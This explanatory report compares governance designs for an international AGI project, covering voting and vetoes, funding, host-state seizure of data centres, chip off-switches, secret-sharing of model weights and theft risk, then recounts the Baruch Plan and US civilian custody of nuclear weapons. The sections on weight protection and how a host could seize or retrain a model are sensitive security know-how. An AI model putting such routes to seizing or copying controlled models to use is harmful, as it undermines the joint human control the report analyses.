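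Intelsat partly supports this reply. The United States gave up its majority, as its negotiators had expected when they promised to renegotiate in return for a fast and favourable deal. But they also tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. The 1964 agreement set a target of 1 January 1970 for permanent rules, which came three years late.

The United States could probably have delayed them further. The interim agreement stayed in force until its successor replaced it, and two thirds of the member states, together holding at least two thirds of the cost shares, had to accept the successor. The other members did not hold enough of the cost shares to do this without the United States.

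In 1964, all sides expected the American technological lead to shrink. Forethought thinks the Europeans could therefore expect to bargain from a stronger position later. But if the leading country used an AGI project to increase its lead, its partners could be much weaker five years after AGI than when they signed. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing.

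MacAskill's draft does not explain what happens if the deadline passes without an agreement. Amendments need two thirds of the votes, and the other countries have at most 48 per cent when all equity votes, so they could not impose new rules. The deadline would be more credible if the project automatically lost its authority to deploy new models when the interim period ended.

Forethought argues for a coalition of democracies rather than a body in which the whole world votes, partly because of the number of people each would represent. Moving from one ruler to a government that represents 100 million people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. People count as represented in this calculation even if their government always loses the vote. In MacAskill's project, the American government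 could always outvote all the others together on ordinary matters.

Forethought also fears that worldwide voting would increase the risk of authoritarian rule. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. These views about government at home are relevant, but they are weak evidence of how a country's diplomats would vote on an AI's principles.

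### Councils with vetoes

Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, the Executive Council can act only if the United States and China both agree, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. Other parties may join some discussions by invitation but have no vote on the council.

If the two powers disagree, the existing restrictions remain in place. That is a sensible default for an agreement meant to stop dangerous development, but it could make the limits hard to tighten as training methods improve. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general can change the limits immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so one government could restore a looser limit by withholding its consent.

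The vetoes also apply to individual projects. When a mid-sized training run needs approval, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give it in writing. A French laboratory training a translation model of that size would therefore need permission from both, unless the technical body had exempted such work.

Any power that later joined the council would also receive a veto. A larger council would represent more of the world but would probably agree less often. Scher and colleagues start with a small council partly because fewer governments can change the rules more quickly.

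A UN-led project could face a similar difficulty in the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a substantive resolution. In a comparison of designs written for Forethought, MacAskill lists as an advantage of a coalition that it would be less vulnerable to stalemate there than a UN-led project. He does not develop the point, and its strength depends on what the project would need from the Security Council.

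The General Assembly can create a scientific body without the Security Council's approval, and states can found a separate organisation by treaty, as they did with the IAEA. But binding UN sanctions would need the Security Council's approval, and the two leading AI powers could veto sanctions against themselves. The same problem divided negotiators over atomic energy in 1946.

MacAskill's coalition would avoid the Russian and Chinese vetoes, but the United States would still have one, because no proposal could reach a majority of all the equity without its votes.

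### Shares with unequal votes

In Bostrom's AGI Corp, shareholders would vote instead of governments, and some shares could carry more votes than others. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, A, B and C, which all receive profits but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone in the world might be able to buy class A shares. Classes B and C could be open only to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI, and the company could give the class C shares to key parties as founders.

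With these numbers, control could be far more concentrated than ownership. Suppose the company had a million shares, 1,000 in class C and the rest in class A. The class C shares would carry a million votes and the class A shares 999,000, so 0.1 per cent of the shares would carry a majority of the votes. A country that reached Bostrom's suggested ceiling of 20 per cent of the shares, all in class A, would have only about 10 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says that both profits and votes should ideally be widely distributed, but the share classes would not ensure this.

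He argues that even unequal share ownership could be fairer to the world than a project nationalised by the United States. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for an American national project in which every American had an equal stake. The difference is modest, and the comparison assumes that influence follows ownership. With class C shares, influence could easily be more unequal than in the national project.

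Many shareholders would not cast their own votes either. Bostrom cites research showing that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500. He compares the managers to elected representatives, but people who put their pensions in an index fund rarely choose it for its manager's views on AI.

As a further safeguard, Bostrom suggests giving several countries a cryptographic key each, which they would use to send regular messages to the company's data centres. If enough countries, perhaps two thirds, stopped sending them, the data centres would shut down. No single foreign country could stop the company, but a large group could, even if it had lost every shareholder vote.

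### Who appoints the people in charge

A board that meets a few times a year leaves much of the power with whoever runs the body between meetings. The 1964 Intelsat agreement gave this job to the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private American company. According to Forethought, COMSAT's 15-member board had six representatives of international carriers, six of the general public, and three members appointed by the US President. COMSAT also signed the operating agreement for the United States, so it had the largest vote on the committee that supervised its work. Its partners had some leverage, because COMSAT's fee was among the fourteen decisions that needed their votes.

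Under the permanent rules, Intelsat's own staff took over management after a transition that lasted until 1979. The United Nations text makes the executive staff responsible to the board, where votes were weighted, but gives the assembly, where each government had one vote, a role in appointing the director general. Small states therefore had some influence over choosing the director, though large investors had the most influence over the director's work.

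In the plan by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council appoints the director-general to a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the director before it ends. Since the council acts by consensus, either country could apparently block the recall of a director it liked, though the other could still veto the director's decisions.

MacAskill does not mention a director. His board would consist of representatives from countries that had made more than 1 per cent of the investment. The eight smaller founders would share 15 per cent, an average of just under 1.9 per cent each, so an unequal split could leave one of them without a seat.

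If the project hired an AI company, the company's chief executive could have more practical control than any of the governors. Forethought warns elsewhere that the head of a private AGI company might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Hiring the company as a contractor would not remove this danger. The draft treaty makes choosing the contractor a major decision, but does not give the board a right to dismiss the contractor's chief executive.

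The danger increases with the speed of events. Bostrom argues that the faster the transition to AGI, the more the outcome would depend on the values and competence of the people in key positions, as in a military campaign where commanders in the field have to use their own judgment. A director might deploy a model before the board had time to vote. Bostrom suggests that AGI Corp's board could meet more often than most and that the government could place its own representatives inside the company, so that somebody with the power to object would hear of such a decision sooner.

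## Who would pay, and who would hold the computers and the models?

Governments that fund an international AI body or host its data centres have power beyond their votes. A member that loses a vote can still stop paying, and a state can still send police into data centres on its territory.

### Four ways to pay

CERN charges its members according to their national income. For 2026, CERN lists Germany's share as 20.4 per cent and France's as 13.0 per cent. France's share is CHF 159.7 million, which implies a total of about CHF 1.23 billion from all member states.

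Paying more gives a state little formal control. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) needed the Finance Committee's approval, which required a majority of states that together paid at least 51 per cent of the contributions. But the committee only makes a recommendation, and the Council then decided by a simple majority of states. Germany and France together pay a third of the contributions but have only one vote each in the Council.

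CERN's member states have more leverage when they threaten to leave. In 2022 the CERN Council excused Ukraine, an associate member, from half a year's payment and raised the member states' contributions to cover the CHF 500,000 gap, according to a later CERN resolution. If Germany left, the others would have to pay about 26 per cent more to make up for its share.

Bostrom notes that Intelsat's members were investors who expected a financial return and received one. Leaving a profitable network means giving up future income, so an investor has more reason to stay than a member of CERN does. The AGI project MacAskill describes for Forethought would work the same way, and would sell some of its equity in stages to pay for successive training runs. Buyers would have the most influence just before each sale, when the project needed their money. The prospect of profit would also give every investor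 a reason to favour releasing a model early.

ITER, the fusion experiment under construction in southern France, receives most of its contributions in kind. Its members (China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States) manufacture parts such as magnets and ship them to the site. A member can delay the whole project by delivering an essential part late, but it no longer controls the part after delivery. MacAskill's draft treaty also accepts goods and services in place of money, so the Netherlands might supply chip-making machines. By contrast, a state that lends processor time on its own computers, as the EFAI founders are considering, can withdraw it at any time.

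Selling shares requires the least from governments. Bostrom expects the money for AGI Corp to come from private investors and from funds that states already have, such as public pension funds. Shareholders can vote, collect dividends and sell. However, a government that sold its whole stake in protest would only pass it to another owner, and the company would keep the money it had raised. The sale might lower the share price and make it harder to raise money later, but it would not shut down any chips.

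### What a body could afford

The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* (2024) estimates that competitive computing for a European laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years. The think tank, since renamed the Centre for Future Generations, says in *Building CERN for AI* that most of the money would come from the EU and member countries. The Parliament Magazine's *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* compares the sum to a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund.

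The EU has firm plans for much less. EuroHPC, a partnership of the European Commission, 35 states and three private associations, buys and runs supercomputers. *Compute for Good* (2024) gives its budget as around €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, and only part of that is for AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* mentions the much larger €200 billion that the EU's InvestAI initiative is meant to mobilise, including €20 billion for very large AI computing centres. That is an announced target, and much of the money would have to come from private investors.

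Companies spend far more. After the first quarter of 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

The table converts a year's funding from each source into computing power. It assumes half the money buys H100 chips at their 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed, and a franc, a euro and a dollar are worth the same. Newer chips do more work for the money, so the ratios between the rows are more reliable than the absolute numbers. The last column shows how long the chips would take to perform 10^27 FLOP, MacAskill's limit on unapproved training.

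| Source of money | Per year | H100 chips | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC budget, 2021–27 | €1 billion | 16,000 | 5 years |
| CERN contributions, 2026 | CHF 1.23 billion | 20,000 | 4 years |
| Proposed European "CERN for AI", 2024 costing | €10–12 billion | 160,000–190,000 | 5–6 months |
| Four largest companies' plans, 2026 | $725 billion | 11.6 million | 2.5 days |

A body with CERN's income could repeat GPT-4's training run in about a month. That would be enough for a good deal of safety research, and an inspectorate might need less, but the body could not keep up with AI companies. The proposed European laboratory could train one large model in about half a year, though that would leave few chips for anything else.

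MacAskill's proposal is much larger. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue, more than 800 years of contributions to CERN. If founders invested in proportion to their equity, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other eight founders would pay $150 billion between them. Outside buyers would supply $230 billion. The remaining $100 billion has no obvious source, because the plan reserves that tenth of the equity for countries in good standing and does not ask them to pay for it. If the investors covered the gap in proportion to their shares, the United States would pay about $578 billion.

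### Who would own the results

In MacAskill's draft treaty, the project owns the intellectual property, including the models, even though it hires a company to develop them. Giving a company the right to sell the technology would be a major decision. Members would share the profits in proportion to their investment. The draft promises countries in good standing some of the profits and "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", but does not define "fair".

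AGI Corp would own its models, and its shareholders would own the company. But the country where a company is incorporated normally gets most of the tax on its profits. Suppose AGI Corp made $100 billion in profit, foreigners owned half the shares, and the United States charged its current federal corporate rate of 21 per cent. The US government would collect $21 billion, leaving at most $39.5 billion for the foreign owners. Bostrom thinks other countries could probably negotiate better tax terms in an organisation like Intelsat. The host country could also raise the rate later, and Bostrom accepts that taxes close to 100 per cent would amount to confiscation.

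None of these terms settles who has custody of the weights and the chips.

### How a host state could take a data centre

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act lets the US President compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. Read literally, the Act might allow the government to monopolise the computers needed for frontier AI without nationalising any company. Whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts is disputed.

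For an international project, officials could give such an order to the company that operates the American sites. Most of its engineers would live in the United States and might face prosecution if they refused. If the project claimed legal immunity, the government could send police or soldiers to seize the building, cut its links to the other members and demand the passwords. Bostrom thinks an AGI company would be a more tempting target than a defence contractor because it could have enormous profits and few employees to defend it politically.

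MacAskill's plan therefore puts half the project's computing power outside the United States. The American planners of 1946 hoped to spread atomic plants among nations for a similar reason. The host might not attempt a seizure if it knew that its partners would still have working data centres and that, as Bostrom points out about AGI Corp, foreign governments could retaliate by seizing the assets on their own soil.

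But half the chips may be enough to run a model that took all of them to train. The host could also add chips from private data centres on its territory, and the four companies with the $725 billion budget are all American. The draft treaty would allow the whole foreign half to be in one country, such as Britain, in which case the United States would have to persuade or pressure only one other government.

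### Whether a switch would still work

The leaders of all the founding members would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, in case the United States took control after creating AGI. Forethought does not specify whether one leader could use the switches alone. If one leader could, any of nine governments could stop the project, and so could a hacker who broke into the least secure of them. *Taking control* (2023), which presents the MAGIC laboratory as one of three policies to prevent extinction, gives the switch to the laboratory itself. That could help if a model went wrong, but a host country that seized the laboratory would also control the switch.

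Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes that the United States might reject foreign switches. As a milder alternative, it suggests that each founder own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only those. If the chips were divided in proportion to equity, the United States would keep 52 per cent of them even if its partners destroyed all of theirs.

A shutdown switch would have to be inside the data centre's chips to keep working for long after the host seized the site. The host's electricians could soon bypass a switch on the power supply, and its programmers could remove a shutdown command from the software.

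*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how to build an off-switch into a chip. Each chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each of which controls some of the circuits the chip needs to compute. From time to time, a block generates a random number and sends it to whoever has authority over the chip. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations, which runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops and the chip fails.

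The partners could shut down chips in a captured building by withholding the next licence, so they would not need to get a shutdown signal inside. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to repair a broken connection but also let the host keep using the chips until the licences ran out. A chip's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the host would need new licences if it moved the chips elsewhere. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5 per cent of an H100.

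Nobody has yet put this design into AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates hardware off-switches as still needing research and development. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop related controls for chips, and another four years to deploy them widely. Controls in firmware, the software built into a chip, would be quicker, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that these are not meant to provide perfect security.

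It is also uncertain how well the blocks would resist a government. Petrie designed them mainly against a secret private project with perhaps $1 billion to spend, and considers defending against a state with open access to the chips a more ambitious goal. A state laboratory could cut into a chip and alter its circuits, but Ansari thinks it implausible that anyone could do this to thousands of chips one by one. He worries more that someone could add a back door to every chip during design or manufacture. This is a particular problem if the United States is the host, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of the finished chips.

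Ansari argues that protection against states does not have to be perfect as long as tampering leaves evidence, as with the IAEA's safeguards. That standard is reasonable for catching a state that cheats in secret, but it would do much less against a host state that had already sent soldiers into the building and did not mind being detected.

### Nine key holders, six needed

Shutting down the chips does not protect the weights, because the host could copy them to other chips. MacAskill therefore wants to encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agree. In the newsletter edition of his note, he suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method Adi Shamir published in 1979.

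Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, and give each person one point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

For nine founders with six needed, the straight line becomes a curve:

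f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the key that decrypts the weights, and a₁ to a₅ are random numbers. The first founder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Any six of these points determine the curve and so reveal s. If the computer does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, five points reveal nothing about s.

Unlocking the weights would require six of the nine founders to combine their parts of the key, so any four could keep the weights locked by refusing. The four founders from the chip supply chain could therefore block access on their own, and the five that share intelligence would need one more founder to unlock the weights. If three founders lost their parts, the other six could still recover the key.

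Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave out the United States. It would therefore have no veto over the keys, despite holding 52 per cent of the equity, and six partners could unlock the model against its wishes and run it in their own half of the data centres. The United States might demand an extra lock that only it could open. That would protect it from its partners, but would also let one government keep everyone else from using the model.

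### What happens when the model runs

The arithmetic protects a model in storage, but to run the model on ordinary chips, somebody has to decrypt the weights and load them into memory. If this happens in Texas with the consent of six founders, whoever controls the building may be able to copy the weights and would then no longer need anyone's key. They could make the copy during normal work, months before a seizure. Engineers have proposed several ways to prevent this.

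One way to protect a model's weights is to encrypt them so that only particular chips can decrypt them, inside a protected part of the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds a tamper-proof enclosure and a second processor that checks how the chip is used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes enclosures that delete their keys when someone tries to open them. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes weights tied to particular chips as unlikely to withstand physical attack unless engineers substantially harden the chips. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that even the most advanced protected systems depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one can expose the weights. It proposes a single device, built only to hold and run the weights, with as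 few connections as possible.

Another option is to split the model between sites so that none has all of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an internationally monitored data centre could perform a small but crucial part of the computation, such as one layer of the model. If that data centre were in Britain and the rest of the model in the United States, each word fragment the model produced would require a round trip across the Atlantic. Each round trip would take about 70 milliseconds, limiting a conversation to roughly 14 fragments a second, which is tolerable for a chat but slow for an AI agent with a long task. A host that held all the other layers could probably also train a replacement for the missing one at a small fraction of the original cost.

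A third approach builds a lock into the weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) presents a model that its owner can keep updating but that does not work properly without authorisation, even if it is stolen from protected hardware. This would make a stolen file less useful. But an authorised model has to run somewhere, and a host that controls the site could try to take the authorisation along with the weights.

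The most thorough solution would be never to decrypt the weights. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) shows how to compute on encrypted data when three parties each hold part of the key and all three must cooperate to decrypt a result. The method fitted a statistical model of survival times, and its results differed from the ordinary calculation by less than two trillionths. In principle, a data centre's operator could run an encrypted AI model this way without seeing the weights. But computing on encrypted data is far slower than ordinary computing, and frontier models are vastly larger than a survival model, so this is not yet practical for them.

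### Whether the host could start again

Even if all these devices work, and the chips in the captured data centres stop and the weights stay locked, the host may still have the contractor's engineers, the training data and the code. It could use them to train the model again on other chips. A training run that took three months on all the project's chips would take about six months on half as many comparable chips. The host could shorten this by distillation, which means training a new model on an older model's answers, if it had saved enough answers while it still had lawful access.

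A host that wanted its model back within months would need a very large data centre, which would be hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate one with around 10,000 H100s, and on the assumptions used above, that many chips would take almost eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP. The host's partners would therefore have some time to respond, but their switches would not affect chips that belonged to private American companies.

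Preventing retraining would require a lock on every large group of advanced chips in the country, including those outside the project. Belfield describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after all parties gave cryptographic approval. Ansari classes such controls as speculative. No prototype exists, and it is unclear what should happen if one party fails to answer. Locking all these chips would also give foreign governments a veto over much of the American AI industry, which would be far harder to accept than a veto over one jointly owned project.

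### Whether spreading the project helps thieves

The measures that protect the project from its host could expose it to spies. Secrets are difficult to keep with a worldwide staff, and Bostrom points out that some employees might have diplomatic protection. He would distribute AGI Corp's data centres only as far as security allows. Forethought also lists the larger number of participants as a possible weakness, though it expects a monopoly on AGI to make the weights easier to secure.

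The effect of adding sites depends on what each site holds. Suppose a thief has a 5 per cent chance each year of breaking into any given site, and that the break-ins are independent. With a complete copy of the weights at one site, the annual risk of theft is 5 per cent. With complete copies at nine sites, it is 37 per cent. But if each of the nine sites holds only one part of a key, and the thief needs six parts, the annual risk that the key is stolen is about one in a million. Real break-ins are not independent, since one software flaw could expose all nine sites, so the true risk to the key would be higher. Still, it makes sense to split the key among many sites and run the full model at only a few.

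A plausible compromise would be two or three large sites in different countries, with parts of the key held in all nine. Each site would still need protection from foreign intelligence services. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. In practice, that help would come mostly from the host country's security services, so each site would rely for protection on the government most able to seize it.

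## What happened when states tried to take atomic energy out of military hands?

In 1946 the United States tried to take atomic energy out of military hands in two ways. It proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for bombs, but the Soviet Union blocked the plan. Congress also moved the American programme from the army to a civilian commission, which took over on 1 January 1947. Twenty years later the United States had about 31,000 nuclear warheads.

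### An authority that would own the mines

In January 1946, General Leslie Groves still ran the Manhattan Project, the army programme that had built the bomb during the war. That month the Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study controls on atomic energy. Groves sat on the committee, but five consultants did most of the work. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the main influence on what they wrote.

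Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, started from the idea most people had at the time, that states should promise not to build bombs and inspectors should check. They unanimously abandoned it. They argued that a reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, so an inspector would have to judge what its owner meant to do with the plutonium. Watching a single uranium separation plant would take about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual employees whatever their rank. Good scientists would not want the work, and inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind and could hardly search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

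Inspection would also leave governments competing for uranium and afraid of one another. Barnard and colleagues thought this fear would give them a strong reason to cheat, because a government that suspected its rival of a secret programme would want one too.

They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. Only the Authority could mine them, make plutonium or enrich uranium. It would be illegal for anyone else to open a uranium mine, even if the owner sincerely wanted to generate electricity. Inspectors would then only have to find illegal plants, instead of working out whether a lawful plant was doing something unlawful.

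The proposal for international control of atomic energy relied on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and on rich deposits of it occurring in few places. Barnard and colleagues conceded that the problem would be "vastly more difficult" if clay or iron could also sustain a chain reaction.

States and companies would keep the activities that could not easily lead to a bomb, such as medical research with radioactive tracers. They could also run power reactors on fuel leased from the Authority that had been "denatured", or mixed with something that made it unusable in a bomb. But the Authority's own plants would have to make that fuel, and those plants would generate about as much power as the reactors that used it. Roughly half of all atomic power would therefore remain an international monopoly.

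Denaturing soon came into doubt. The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) records that Groves called leading project scientists together to work out how much safety it offered. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of these negotiations written with AI in mind, calls denaturing technically impossible. That is true enough of plutonium but overstated for uranium, since mixing bomb-grade uranium with ordinary uranium makes it useless for weapons until somebody enriches it again.

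### What would happen if a state seized a plant

Barnard and colleagues did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against their host country. They wrote that a UN guard "could be little more than a token". Instead, the charter would spread mines, plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a "strategic balance", so that a country that seized the plants on its own soil would gain no lasting advantage.

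Suppose the Authority had comparable plants in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government seized the one on its territory. The other two governments would know at once, because the Authority's staff would have lost control of the plant. They could respond without waiting for proof that the Soviet Union wanted bombs. While the Soviet Union was still working to make bombs, the United States and Britain could take over the plants on their own territory and start making bombs too. Soviet leaders could foresee this, so they would have less reason to seize the plant.

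How quickly a country could build a bomb would depend on what it had seized. Barnard and colleagues estimated that material from a power reactor with denatured fuel could yield a few weapons after two or three years. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN, said a seized production plant might yield a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if the country had prepared in secret. To lengthen the warning, the Authority would keep its stocks small and, where it could, in a form unsuitable for bombs.

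The balance would have worked only because each host country could become a nuclear power within a year or so. If the plan had collapsed, armies would have got atomic weapons back, and more countries would have been able to make them than before. A country with no plant would have had to rely on a friendly country that had one. The plan would have taken weapons research away from national armies without ending it, because the Authority would have done its own research on atomic explosives so that it could recognise new routes to a bomb.

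The Americans would not have had to disarm at the start. Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to take control of raw materials first, and left negotiators to decide when the United States would stop making bombs and hand over its plants. They assured American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan broke down at any point during the transition, which gave Soviet readers a reason to be suspicious.

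### Punishment, the veto and who would disarm first

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces Baruch's speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the original plan's Authority, although Zaidi and Dafoe think he shifted mining and refining towards private industry. His largest addition was a set of penalties that states would agree in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or wilfully obstructing its work. No great power would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape them. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

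Some delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, thought it was pointless because, if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, even by going to war, without a vote. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with him. Removing the veto might have made a war against the violator look more legitimate, but it would not have provided troops to fight it.

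The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a different plan five days later.

| | Baruch's proposal | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them | States ban the making and use of atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States disposes of them once controls and punishments are working | States destroy all bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
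| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages them | They stay in national hands |
| Oversight | The Authority runs plants, licenses safer work and inspects | Two committees under the Security Council exchange information and check compliance |
| Punishment | The treaty fixes penalties, and no state can veto them | Each state punishes violators under its own law, and the veto remains |

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before they had a reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to show foreigners its uranium while the Americans still had bombs and could back out. Wallace compared Baruch's plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium,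 before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

When the commission voted at the end of December 1946, ten members supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the abstentions were enough to block it. In a later statement published by the United Nations, the Soviet delegation described the commission's task as prohibiting atomic weapons, as part of a general reduction of armaments. The talks continued, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, an essay that draws lessons for AI, the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

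### Rival explanations of the failure

Some historians put much of the blame on Baruch. Gregg Herken, whose history Zaidi and Dafoe rely on heavily, writes that Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan and became trapped by his own speeches about the veto. Shane Maddock goes further and treats the plan as a propaganda ploy. On either account, a more patient negotiator who proposed a fairer order of steps might have made more progress.

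Other historians doubt that Stalin would have agreed to any plan acceptable to the Americans. Zaidi and Dafoe report that many of them think the Soviet Union put forward Gromyko's proposal for propaganda and perhaps to learn about the American programme. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

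American support was weak too. Many officials thought the United States needed the bomb to defend Europe, because it had sent most of its wartime army home. They also expected the American monopoly to last for many years. Groves, whose name was on the letter recommending the original plan, believed the United States could give up the bomb only if states could outlaw war itself and enforce the ban, and he doubted they could.

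Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any of several causes could have produced the failure alone. The deepest was a conflict between openness and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed where Soviet laboratories and factories were, which would have helped the Americans bomb them. This explanation is more convincing than Baruch's vanity because any negotiator would have faced the same conflict. But it does not prove that failure was inevitable, because historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and nobody tested whether Stalin would have accepted a plan that disarmed both sides in parallel.

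In a study covered in Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues compare this failure with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that the treaty became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1946, so it had no such position to protect.

Domestic politics also did some harm to the effort to put atomic energy under international control. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy into winning civilian control at home than into examining the plans for international control.

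### A civilian commission for the American bomb

In October 1945 Congress received the army-backed May-Johnson bill, which would have created a part-time commission with a powerful administrator and allowed serving officers to hold these posts. Senior scientists including Oppenheimer supported it, but most of the younger scientists who had worked on the bomb did not. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a full-time civilian commission.

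People on both sides of the dispute over military control sometimes took positions on secrecy that contradicted their usual views. Leo Szilard and Lilienthal, who generally opposed secrecy, complained that an official history of the bomb had given important information to the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the two men wanted to discredit the army's management. Groves, who generally favoured secrecy, had supported publishing the history.

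McMahon's bill won, but Congress added a Military Liaison Committee to it after news of a Soviet spy ring in early 1946 strengthened those who wanted the military to have a say. Under the Atomic Energy Act that Truman signed in August 1946, five civilians ran the Atomic Energy Commission, and Lilienthal became its first chairman. The commission had to consult the liaison committee, made up of representatives of the armed services, on anything the committee considered relevant to military uses, including making and storing bombs. If the committee objected to a decision, it could take the matter to the service secretaries, who could take it to the President. The Act also required a serving officer to direct the commission's military division.

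The commission owned all the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, along with the plants that made them. It could make bombs only with the President's consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year. The President could also order it to hand weapons to the armed forces, and the Act gave it no power to refuse.

### Who held the bombs, and how many there were

At first the commission had custody of even finished weapons, although soldiers guarded the storage sites. In July 1948 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, asked Truman to transfer the weapons to the armed forces. Truman refused because, according to Forrestal's diary, he did not want some dashing lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop one.

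At the time, crews carried a bomb's nuclear core separately and inserted it before use, so the air force could not start an atomic war by itself while civilians held the cores. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman transferred nine cores to the air force. President Eisenhower handed over most of the stockpile during the 1950s, and President Johnson completed the transfer in 1967. By then engineers were sealing the core inside the weapon, so civilians could no longer withhold it while a bomber stood ready with the rest.

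The US Department of Defense published the size of the historical stockpile in 2010.

| Year | US warheads | Who had custody |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | The army |
| 1947 | 13 | The civilian commission |
| 1950 | 299 | The commission, for all nuclear cores |
| 1951 | 438 | The commission, except for the cores given to the air force |
| 1959 | 12,298 | Mostly the armed forces |
| 1967 | 31,255 | The armed forces |

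Civilian custody did not keep the arsenal small. The stockpile grew 23-fold between 1947 and 1950, while the commission still held every core. The military said how many weapons it wanted, the President approved production, and the commission built them. Nobody can know how many bombs the army would have built if the May-Johnson bill had passed, but by 1967 the commission had produced more than any plausible war would have needed.

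The commission did try to stop one weapon, the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against an urgent programme to build it, and three of the five commissioners agreed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the bomb, and in January 1950 Truman ordered the commission to go ahead. Civilian control had given the opponents a formal way to make their case, but the President could overrule them.

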